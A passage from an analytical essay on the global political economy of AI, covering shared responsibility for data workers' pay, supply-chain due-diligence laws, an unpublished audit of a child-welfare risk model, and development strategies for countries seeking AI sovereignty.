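- *Interest* means having a stake in change. The worker has the greatest interest in better pay. Her employer has some too, because a minimum that applied to all labelling companies would stop rivals from undercutting it.
- *Collective ability* belongs to people who are already organised. In 2023, content moderators and data workers in Nairobi voted to form a union. A French union or a university that buys AI services could also put pressure on suppliers.

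The criteria point to different people, and no formula exists for weighing them. Young defends the third criterion, which may seem to burden the victim, by distinguishing responsibility from fault. She also cites research suggesting that factory monitoring often fails when it leaves workers out. It is reasonable to ask workers who share an office in Antananarivo to take part, but much harder to ask this of a Venezuelan who labels images at home and never meets another worker.

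The more serious objection is that nobody enforces a duty that everyone shares. A client can publish a statement about responsible AI and say it has done its part, and no court can rule that it hasn't. The need to act together also gives everyone a reason to wait for someone else to go first. Suppose wages make up 40% of a labelling company's price. If the company alone doubles wages, it has to charge 40% more and will probably lose the client. If all its competitors doubled theirs too, it could keep the client.

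Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, would rather extend liability. They object that Young holds people liable only if the harm would have been smaller without them. If ten people push a rock down a hill onto a car when five would have been enough, the car's owner could still hold them jointly and severally liable, which means claiming the full cost from any one of them, who can then try to recover shares from the rest. Barry and Macdonald would ask whether someone could have foreseen the harm and avoided it without great sacrifice. They also argue that people may have a duty to find out more about their connections. If so, a company that had never asked what its data workers earned could not use its accountability horizon as an excuse.

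Their argument works well for unpaid tasks or unsafe conditions. When a wage is low but lawful, a court still needs a standard that somebody has failed to meet, and Young argued that the accepted standard may itself be unjust. Gunnemyr objects to Young's model in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, arguing that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. That seems right about those with power, since a government that buys no data work could still press for an international pay standard.

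The two models fit together best if people use their shared political responsibility to get better rules, which courts and inspectors can then enforce.

### Three ledgers for the same emissions

Climate policymakers have decades of experience dividing responsibility for a harm with many causes. Suppose a Chinese steelworks burns coal that a Swiss company mined in Australia, and the steel goes into a washing machine sold in Britain. The emissions are assigned to China if counted by territory, to Britain if counted by consumption, and to the mining company if counted by fossil fuel producer.

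The three ledgers give very different totals for the United Kingdom. The first two figures below come from British government statistics, and the third from Carbon Majors, a database that traces emissions to the companies that extracted the fuel or made the cement.

| Ledger | What it counts | Million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | A demand it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | Emissions inside the UK | About 430 (2021) | Clean up British power stations, homes and cars |
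| Consumption | Emissions from making what people in the UK buy | About 700 (2021) | Charge for the carbon in imports |
| Producing company | Emissions from the fuel that Shell and BP extract, mostly when customers burn it | About 760 (2023) | Make the two companies pay for damage, or extract less |

Adding the rows would count some emissions two or three times. The last row also follows the headquarters rule, because Shell and BP are based in London but extract most of their fuel elsewhere.

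A government can look good on one measure of emissions while another changes little. British territorial emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but emissions from the goods and services Britain consumes have fallen much less, partly because it now imports more of what it used to make. Similarly, if Shell sells an oilfield, its emissions total falls even though the new owner may pump just as much oil.

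Carbon Majors linked half of the world's fossil-fuel and cement emissions in 2024 to 32 companies. Those companies can blame the customers who burned the fuel, and the customers can say they had few alternatives, much as the labelling company and its client blame each other.

One lawsuit has tested whether a company can be liable for a small share of such a harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, feared that a growing glacial lake would flood his home. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protection, about €17,000, because research behind Carbon Majors had attributed 0.47% of historical industrial emissions to RWE. A German appeal court rejected his claim in May 2025 because the flood risk to his house was too low, but it accepted that large emitters can in principle be liable for damage in other countries. At least in that court, then, a company is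 not automatically excused because many others contributed to the harm.

Responsibility for a data worker's pay could be divided in the same three ways. Madagascar would have to enforce its labour law, French buyers would have to pay more, and the leading AI companies would have to change their contracts. But AI's harms have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, so nobody can add a wrong dose to a low wage. Compute is a poor substitute. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that doesn't make it responsible for 11% of the harm.

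### Laws that reach along the chain

Human rights due-diligence laws require a large company to look for abuses among its suppliers and act on what it finds. The company can break the law by not looking, so there is no need to calculate its share of responsibility for the harm.

France passed the first broad law of this kind in 2017. It covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" for their subsidiaries and regular suppliers, and victims can claim compensation for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. In June 2025 a Paris appeal court upheld an order requiring the postal company La Poste to map its risks more precisely. A union had sued the company over undocumented workers at its subcontractors. The law therefore has some force, but an order to improve a plan doesn't raise workers' pay.

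Germany's law has applied since 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. Fines for large companies can reach 2% of turnover, but the law creates no new right to compensation. Companies must regularly check their own operations and direct suppliers, but they must look further only when they have specific indications of an abuse. This gives them a reason not to learn much about the rest of the chain. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to drop the reporting duty and keep fines only for serious violations.

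The EU adopted a more ambitious directive in 2024, then delayed it in 2025 and cut it back in February 2026.

| | 2024 version | After the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
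| First applies | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Compensation for victims | Common EU rules on liability | Left to national law |
| Cap on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

Google and Microsoft are large enough for the directive to cover them, and data work for their models should count as part of their supply chains. But the French clients in Antananarivo include small companies that neither the French law nor the directive covers. The directive also applies mainly to how companies make a product and covers little of what customers do with it, so it would probably not help the patient in São Paulo.

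A large company can also use due diligence to protect itself. It might make its labelling supplier sign a promise of decent wages while still demanding the lowest price. The directive is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to change their own purchasing practices where necessary, but an inspector can check for a signed promise more easily than judge whether a price was fair.

### An audit that nobody published

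These laws help people whose work or resources feed into a large company's products. People harmed by their own government's use of an AI system are in a different position. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report on such systems from their work at Eticas, which audits algorithms. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments across Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years.

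Their most troubling case is a model that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. Local childhood offices in a pilot scheme receive monthly lists of the 5% of children with the highest scores. The score predicts whether a child will enter a programme that separates them from their family, which the developers chose because it was the outcome they could predict best. Officials describe the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated, but many children suffer serious abuse without ever entering such a programme.

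The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect. But at the cut-off that triggers alerts, the model found only 73% of the children who were later separated. Since separation affects about 3 children in 1,000, one can also work out roughly how many alerts would be right if the offices used the model for all 3.9 million. They would flag 195,000 children, and about 11,700 would be separated, so the share of correct alerts would be

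$$\frac{0.73 \times 11{,}700}{195{,}000} \approx 4\%$$

Some of the other 96% may still need help, but a caseworker who hears that the model is "94% accurate" will badly misjudge it. The model also gave higher scores to children from poorer areas. It rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably because it had less data on migrants. Eticas delivered these findings in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published them.

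An academic centre on another continent had helped develop the model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that a country may have no effective "addressee" for its demands if it hosts none of the compute, holds none of the documentation and is a small part of the provider's market. The developer, the cloud company and the local user can each truthfully say that someone else has the duty.

The argument is plausible for a foreign chatbot, but the child-welfare case supports it less well. A national ministry was responsible for the system and had the data, and it could have published the audit or stopped using the scores. In Buenos Aires, campaigners sued over the city's face-recognition system for finding fugitives. Court-ordered experts then found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and judges declared the system unconstitutional.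 The court could rule this way because it had authority over the officials who used the system, wherever the developers were.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard mainly want development banks and foundations to require independent audits, and to make publication a term of the contract before anyone knows the results. As auditors, they would gain from such a rule, but it fits their evidence. An international institution had funded the child-welfare system and prompted the audit, so it could probably have insisted on publication from the start.

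## What can countries outside the core do?

A government can insist on auditing a foreign AI system and still depend on other countries for the model, the chips and the computing power. To become less dependent, it needs to move its country up the AI production chain. World-systems theorists warn that a strategy that works for one country may fail once many adopt it.

### When everyone follows the same strategy

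Arrighi named this problem "the developmentalist illusion" in 1990 and restated the argument a year later in *World Income Inequalities and the Future of Socialism*. He argued that governments had industrialised because rich countries were industrial, but that industry paid less as more countries took it up.

Suppose that exporting AI services can earn a region's countries $12 billion a year between them, and that each country has to spend $2 billion a year to compete. If *n* countries share the market equally, the gain to each, in billions of dollars, is

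$$\frac{12}{n} - 2$$

If one country enters the market alone, it gains $10 billion. If three enter, each gains $2 billion. Six would break even, and eight would lose $500 million each, though the eighth may have followed exactly the same strategy as the first. If the market doubled, twelve countries could break even, but growth helps only if the number of competitors doesn't grow faster than the number of customers.

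Arrighi's evidence is average income per person, as a percentage of the average for Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand together:

| | 1938 | 1960 | 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 21 | 23 | 118 |
| Italy | 32 | 37 | 75 |
| South Korea | no data | 8 | 20 |
| Brazil | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Latin America without Brazil | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| South Asia | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Brazil built steelworks and car plants, but it held the same position in the world economy at the end of the half-century as at the start. Even so, it did better than most poor countries.

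The figures show that few countries caught up, but they don't show that crowding was the reason. Much of the decline came in the 1980s, and Arrighi blames it largely on the United States, which stopped promoting development, pressed poor countries to repay their debts and competed with them for loans. The table also ends before most of China's rise. In 1988 China had twice the population of Arrighi's rich group and about 2% of its income per person. That share has since risen to roughly a fifth. Such a large rise is hard to reconcile with a rigid hierarchy, although relative to the rich group China is still only about where South Korea was in 1988.

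### Are models that anyone can copy an exception?

Every country could benefit from using AI at the same time. A clinic in Nairobi that downloads an open-weight model takes nothing from a clinic in São Paulo that does the same, whereas two steelworks compete for the same customers.

If anyone can download a model, nobody can charge much for it, and the profits go to whoever supplies something scarcer, such as the chips it runs on. Arrighi's warning therefore applies much more to countries that hope to get rich by selling AI than to those that want to use it.

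In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report for the Brookings Institution and the Brussels think tank CEPS, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about applications, where they think most countries can realistically capture value by adapting AI to their own languages, laws and industries. This is plausible for a product that foreigners would struggle to copy, such as software for Brazilian tax law. But applications are cheap to build, which lets newcomers in and also tends to keep profits low.

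Open models don't remove dependence either. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, recommends them as a way to avoid being tied to one developer, but adds that running such a model at scale usually still requires somebody else's chips and cloud services.

Countries that want more than free models have four broad strategies, each with a precedent in older arguments about development.

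| Strategy | Older idea | Current example | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build a national stack | Import substitution | India, South Korea | Paying to duplicate what others already sell |
| Put domestic needs before world prices | Delinking | China, in part | Worse access to the best technology |
| Attract foreign investors | Associated-dependent development | Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates | Foreigners keep much of the control |
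| Pool resources or bargain together | Commodity cartels | Forum of Small States | Members may leave for a better offer |

### Building a national stack

After the Second World War, many Latin American governments adopted import substitution, putting tariffs on manufactured goods so that local factories could learn to make them. Dos Santos objected that the new factories needed imported machines. National AI projects have the same problem because they need imported chips.

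India's government chose Sarvam AI to develop a national foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. South Korea is supporting five teams, and Nigeria worked with the company Awarri on a model for African languages. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the smaller companies selling "sovereign" AI around the world all relied on foreign technology, such as Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories or another country's model. "Sovereign" usually referred to where a system ran and under whose law, more than to who had made its parts.

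American companies sell sovereignty too. Nvidia offers governments complete data centres that it calls "AI factories", and the Stanford team found them in 25 countries. Sales of this kind reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer three broad types of sovereign cloud:

- The American company runs the cloud but adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds.
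- A local company runs the cloud on American technology. In France, for example, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which is built on Google Cloud.
- The customer gets a separate system, cut off from the company's global network and sometimes from the internet.

These products can give a government real control over its data. A locally run cloud, for instance, may make it harder for an American court to demand files. But Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the products often rearrange dependence without ending it. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's tools would have to rewrite a lot of code to change supplier. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which is an admission that such an order could come.

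The study relies on public announcements and covers only selected companies, so it is better evidence of what those companies sell than of how much control buyers get. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author advises Google. These ties make the criticism of the companies' products more credible, if anything, but the advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American suppliers deserves a little more suspicion.

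Tanner and colleagues think a complete national stack is out of reach for almost any country, and warn that governments could spend heavily on systems few people use. Even Europe would struggle to build one. Supporters of EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure, want about €300 billion over ten years. The yearly average is roughly a twentieth of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies expected to spend on computing in 2026.

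Defenders of import substitution would reply that the first product matters less than what people learn by making it. Hyundai's early cars were not very good, and South Korea protected the company for years before it could compete abroad. The argument is reasonable for AI if the engineers who build a mediocre national model go on to make something better, but much weaker if the government mainly buys a finished data centre from Nvidia.

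### Delinking

Amin's alternative is delinking, by which he meant that a country should decide what is worth producing by its own priorities, and then trade in ways that serve them. It would still import what it couldn't make and export enough to pay for those imports. It could also use foreign technology, alongside improved versions of traditional methods. In *A Note on the Concept of Delinking*, Amin (1984) complained that people had begun to use the term almost as a synonym for self-sufficiency.

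He illustrated this with a poor country where 80% of people live in the countryside. At world prices, a city worker seems to produce three times as much as a farmer, so a government that follows those prices will favour the cities. A delinked government would instead set prices so that a year of farm work earned the same as a year of city work.

Amin then compared the two approaches over ten years, assuming that the economy grows by 4.9% a year in both, which he thought was generous to the outward-looking country. In the delinked country, consumption per person rises by 2% a year in both urban and rural areas. In the outward-looking country, most workers' incomes barely grow faster than the population, while middle-class incomes rise by 6.6% a year. Because he assumed equal growth, the comparison can't be used to judge whether delinking would slow growth, which is what most of its critics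 worry about.

Amin developed the model in a book about Maoism, but China's economy grew much faster after the country began opening to foreign trade and investment in 1978. That growth is difficult for his model to explain, though he could fairly reply that the Chinese state kept control of banks and land, so the country opened largely on its own terms.

China also comes closest to delinking in AI. Foreign companies operating there must keep infrastructure in the country and work with local partners, and Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips. This is partly the result of US export controls, which cut those developers off from better chips. A smaller country that gave up Nvidia's chips would have no domestic supplier like Huawei to replace them.

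Smaller countries can use Amin's idea when they decide what to build. Singapore put about $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. A government can fund such a model because its schools and hospitals need it, even if too few speakers of the language could pay for the service to interest a company. In *What is delinking?*, the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel stresses that Amin encouraged trade and cooperation among poorer countries, so he would presumably prefer several of them to share the cost.

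Excluding foreign companies isn't enough to count as delinking. *Delinking or Globalisation* (Nederveen Pieterse, 1994) explains that Amin expected a "popular alliance" to carry out the project. A government that replaced Microsoft with a company owned by the president's friends, or used a national AI model to watch its critics, would have adopted the nationalism without the popular alliance.

### Attracting foreign investors

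Cardoso used the term "associated-dependent development" for growth led by foreign companies in partnership with local business and the state. Malaysia's data centres are a clear example. The country got investment and construction jobs, while the chips and most of the technology remained foreign. The American rule of November 2026 then limited which customers those data centres could serve.

The United Arab Emirates had more money to bargain with, but it still had to accept a foreign partner's control. Under a 2024 deal, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft has operational control and provides the cloud services. Both companies must also meet security conditions in an agreement backed by the US and Emirati governments.

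Governments often compete for data centres with tax breaks. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The American data centre is worth about $10 billion over twelve years, and each year of delay costs it about $550 million. India has offered foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could save an eligible data centre more than $500 million. *The Compute Coalition* argues that India would do better to speed up approvals, which would cost the country less.

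Arrighi's warning helps explain why. A tax holiday makes India more attractive than its rivals if India alone offers one, but if every country offers the same saving, the data centres go roughly where they would have gone anyway and each government loses the revenue. Faster approvals also stop giving a country an advantage once every country has them, but the time saved is still useful. The model's exact figures matter less here, since they rest on public data and many debatable assumptions.

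Investors can also change their minds. OpenAI shelved a data centre project in Britain that the government had treated as part of its plans for sovereign AI. Britain has other investors, but a country that had planned its power grid around one foreign company would be much worse off.

### What oil producers won, and what they did not

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI deals with those of British and American oil companies in the Middle East. Governments of oil-producing countries also relied on foreign companies, but later took back a lot of control.

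In the first half of the twentieth century, oil companies usually worked under concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over large areas of land, and they often called this a partnership. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (now BP) answered disputes with complicated formulas for calculating the government's royalties. Negotiators could argue about the formula, but this made it harder to question whether a British company should control the oil at all.

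In 1962 the United Nations declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. In the 1970s many oil-producing countries nationalised their oil industries or replaced concessions with contracts that gave them more authority. Their oil revenues were enormous, especially after the price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74.

Control over technology was much harder to win. Most engineering and research stayed abroad, and local staff mainly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines. A government might own an oilfield but have little real authority over it if officials couldn't examine how the company worked.

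Yew and colleagues see the same risk in AI training programmes. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, where companies it supports build services on its models. Its NeMo software is free to download, but using it in a commercial product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. The team suggests that governments measure how much technology they gain from a deal. After nationalisation, the Saudi oil company Aramco began scoring its suppliers on local salaries, training and research. A similar score for AI could give more credit for skills that work with any supplier's chips.

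The comparison fails because oil companies and AI companies want different things from the countries they enter. Oil companies came to buy something found only in certain places, so they had to deal with the governments there. AI companies mostly come to sell, and they can build a data centre in many countries. A government that nationalised an oilfield could sell the oil for decades, whereas one that nationalised a data centre would have chips that lose value every year and may not work without the owner's software.

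Yew and colleagues reply that AI companies take resources too, including electricity and data. Iceland, for example, gave OpenAI high-quality Icelandic language data in return for access to its technology. But Iceland probably had less bargaining power than Saudi Arabia, since OpenAI needs that data far less than an oil company needs oil.

### Pooling and bargaining

Oil producers got a better price partly because they acted together through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Their success encouraged other poor countries to demand a New International Economic Order, with better commodity prices and more control over foreign companies. The UN General Assembly adopted a charter on states' economic rights and duties in 1974. In *A propos du Nouvel Ordre Economique International*, Amin asked in 1979 whether anyone could point to progress in a single area. He also doubted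 that what united Third World countries still outweighed what divided them. Oil was one source of division, because many had to import it at OPEC's prices.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that countries hosting AI data centres could gain power similar to OPEC's, since taking even a few percent of the world's supply offline would hurt. But the threat is less credible than a threat to withhold oil, which can be sold later. A new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, so shutting it for six months would lose over $1 billion in revenue. The operator might also move much of the work to another country and never build in the host country again.

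Countries may have better prospects as buyers than as sellers. Singapore and Rwanda led work on an AI policy guide that the Forum of Small States, which has 108 members, presented in 2024. The guide recommends that countries form coalitions to combine their demand. Twenty small countries negotiating one contract for computing power could ask for a lower price and a guarantee against sudden cut-offs. Unlike most strategies discussed here, this one should work better as more countries join. A supplier could try to break up the group by offering one member a special deal, as buyers of raw materials did with commodity cartels.

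Some countries can bargain alone. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" because they have useful technology and ties to both the United States and China. They can delay choosing a side or back each power on different issues, and they can translate between rival sets of rules. The two powers can't easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a country with trusted testing institutions could check and certify systems for both. Singapore has already developed a testing framework and works with other governments' safety institutes.

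Acting as an intermediary between Washington and Beijing could give a small country such as Singapore real influence, but there is room for only a few countries in that role. Both governments would also have to trust the intermediary with sensitive information, which neither seems eager to share.

### Adoption before independence

Many governments are less concerned about dependence than about getting AI into schools, hospitals and businesses soon, and the best products are mostly foreign. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, argues in a framework that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier, and that "partial sovereignty" is normal.

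In an invented example, a foreign AI service would be worth $100 million a year to a country's hospitals and is available now, while a domestic one would be worth $80 million a year but take three years to build. Over ten years, ignoring the costs of buying or building them, the foreign service is worth $1 billion and the domestic one $560 million. If there is a 10% chance each year that the foreign supplier cuts the country off, one cut-off is expected over the decade. The domestic service is then the better choice only if a cut-off would do more than $440 million of damage.

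That is very unlikely for an appointment-booking assistant but could easily happen for software that helps run the national power grid. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that a sudden cut-off is possible, though that one lasted less than three weeks. A hospital can reduce the damage further by keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup. The example leaves out what engineers would learn by building the domestic service, which is the main argument for import substitution.

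Tanner and colleagues offer a similar compromise, which they call "managed interdependence". They would have governments ask four questions about each layer of the AI stack:

1. Would a disruption here hold up everything else?
2. Could the government improve its position within about three to five years?
3. Are there real alternatives to the current supplier?
4. If not, could contracts, technical design or a wider range of partners reduce the risk?

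For most countries, advanced chips are essential, impossible to make at home within five years and available from very few suppliers, so these countries can only manage the risk of dependence. They have more choice of models, including Chinese and American ones with open weights. This seems like sensible advice for a minister with a limited budget. Brookings and CEPS receive funding from several technology companies that would benefit from continued trade, but a government with no such donors could easily reach the same conclusion.

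A world-systems theorist would object that managed interdependence makes a country a more careful customer without changing who earns the profits. Buying from Amazon, Google and Microsoft protects a country if one of them fails or raises its prices, but all three are subject to US jurisdiction.

### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build AI infrastructure together, so that authoritarian states don't set the terms for how people use it. They propose a loose network, led by the United States, whose members would speed up approvals for one another's investments, cooperate on critical minerals and safety research, and agree on how to report incidents. The United States hosts about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing, but local opposition and a shortage of power could slow construction there. Partner countries could offer sites, electricity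 and money, and would get investment and a say in how governments regulate AI.

An obvious objection is that this coalition would preserve the core's advantage. According to the paper, it would "bind the free world into the U.S. technology ecosystem". Of the partners whose electricity the paper adds to America's (Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India), only India is poor. CSET similarly advises that the United States can use chips, cloud services and models to keep allies close while they seek more autonomy. Wallerstein would probably see this as promotion by invitation, in which the core chooses who may rise.

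The Carnegie team could answer that it aims to keep powerful AI in democratic hands, and that equality between countries is a separate goal. It also argues that middle powers acting without Washington would lack the scale to compete with China. That may be right, but the team's own figures show that American allies supply things the United States can't quickly replace. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea makes most of the memory for AI chips, so countries like these can bargain over the terms on which they join.

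A country that offers only land and electricity has less bargaining power, because many others can offer the same. Kenya or Indonesia might benefit more from a binding promise that the US government would give notice before cutting off a service than from another American data centre, though the US government would probably find the data centre easier to offer.
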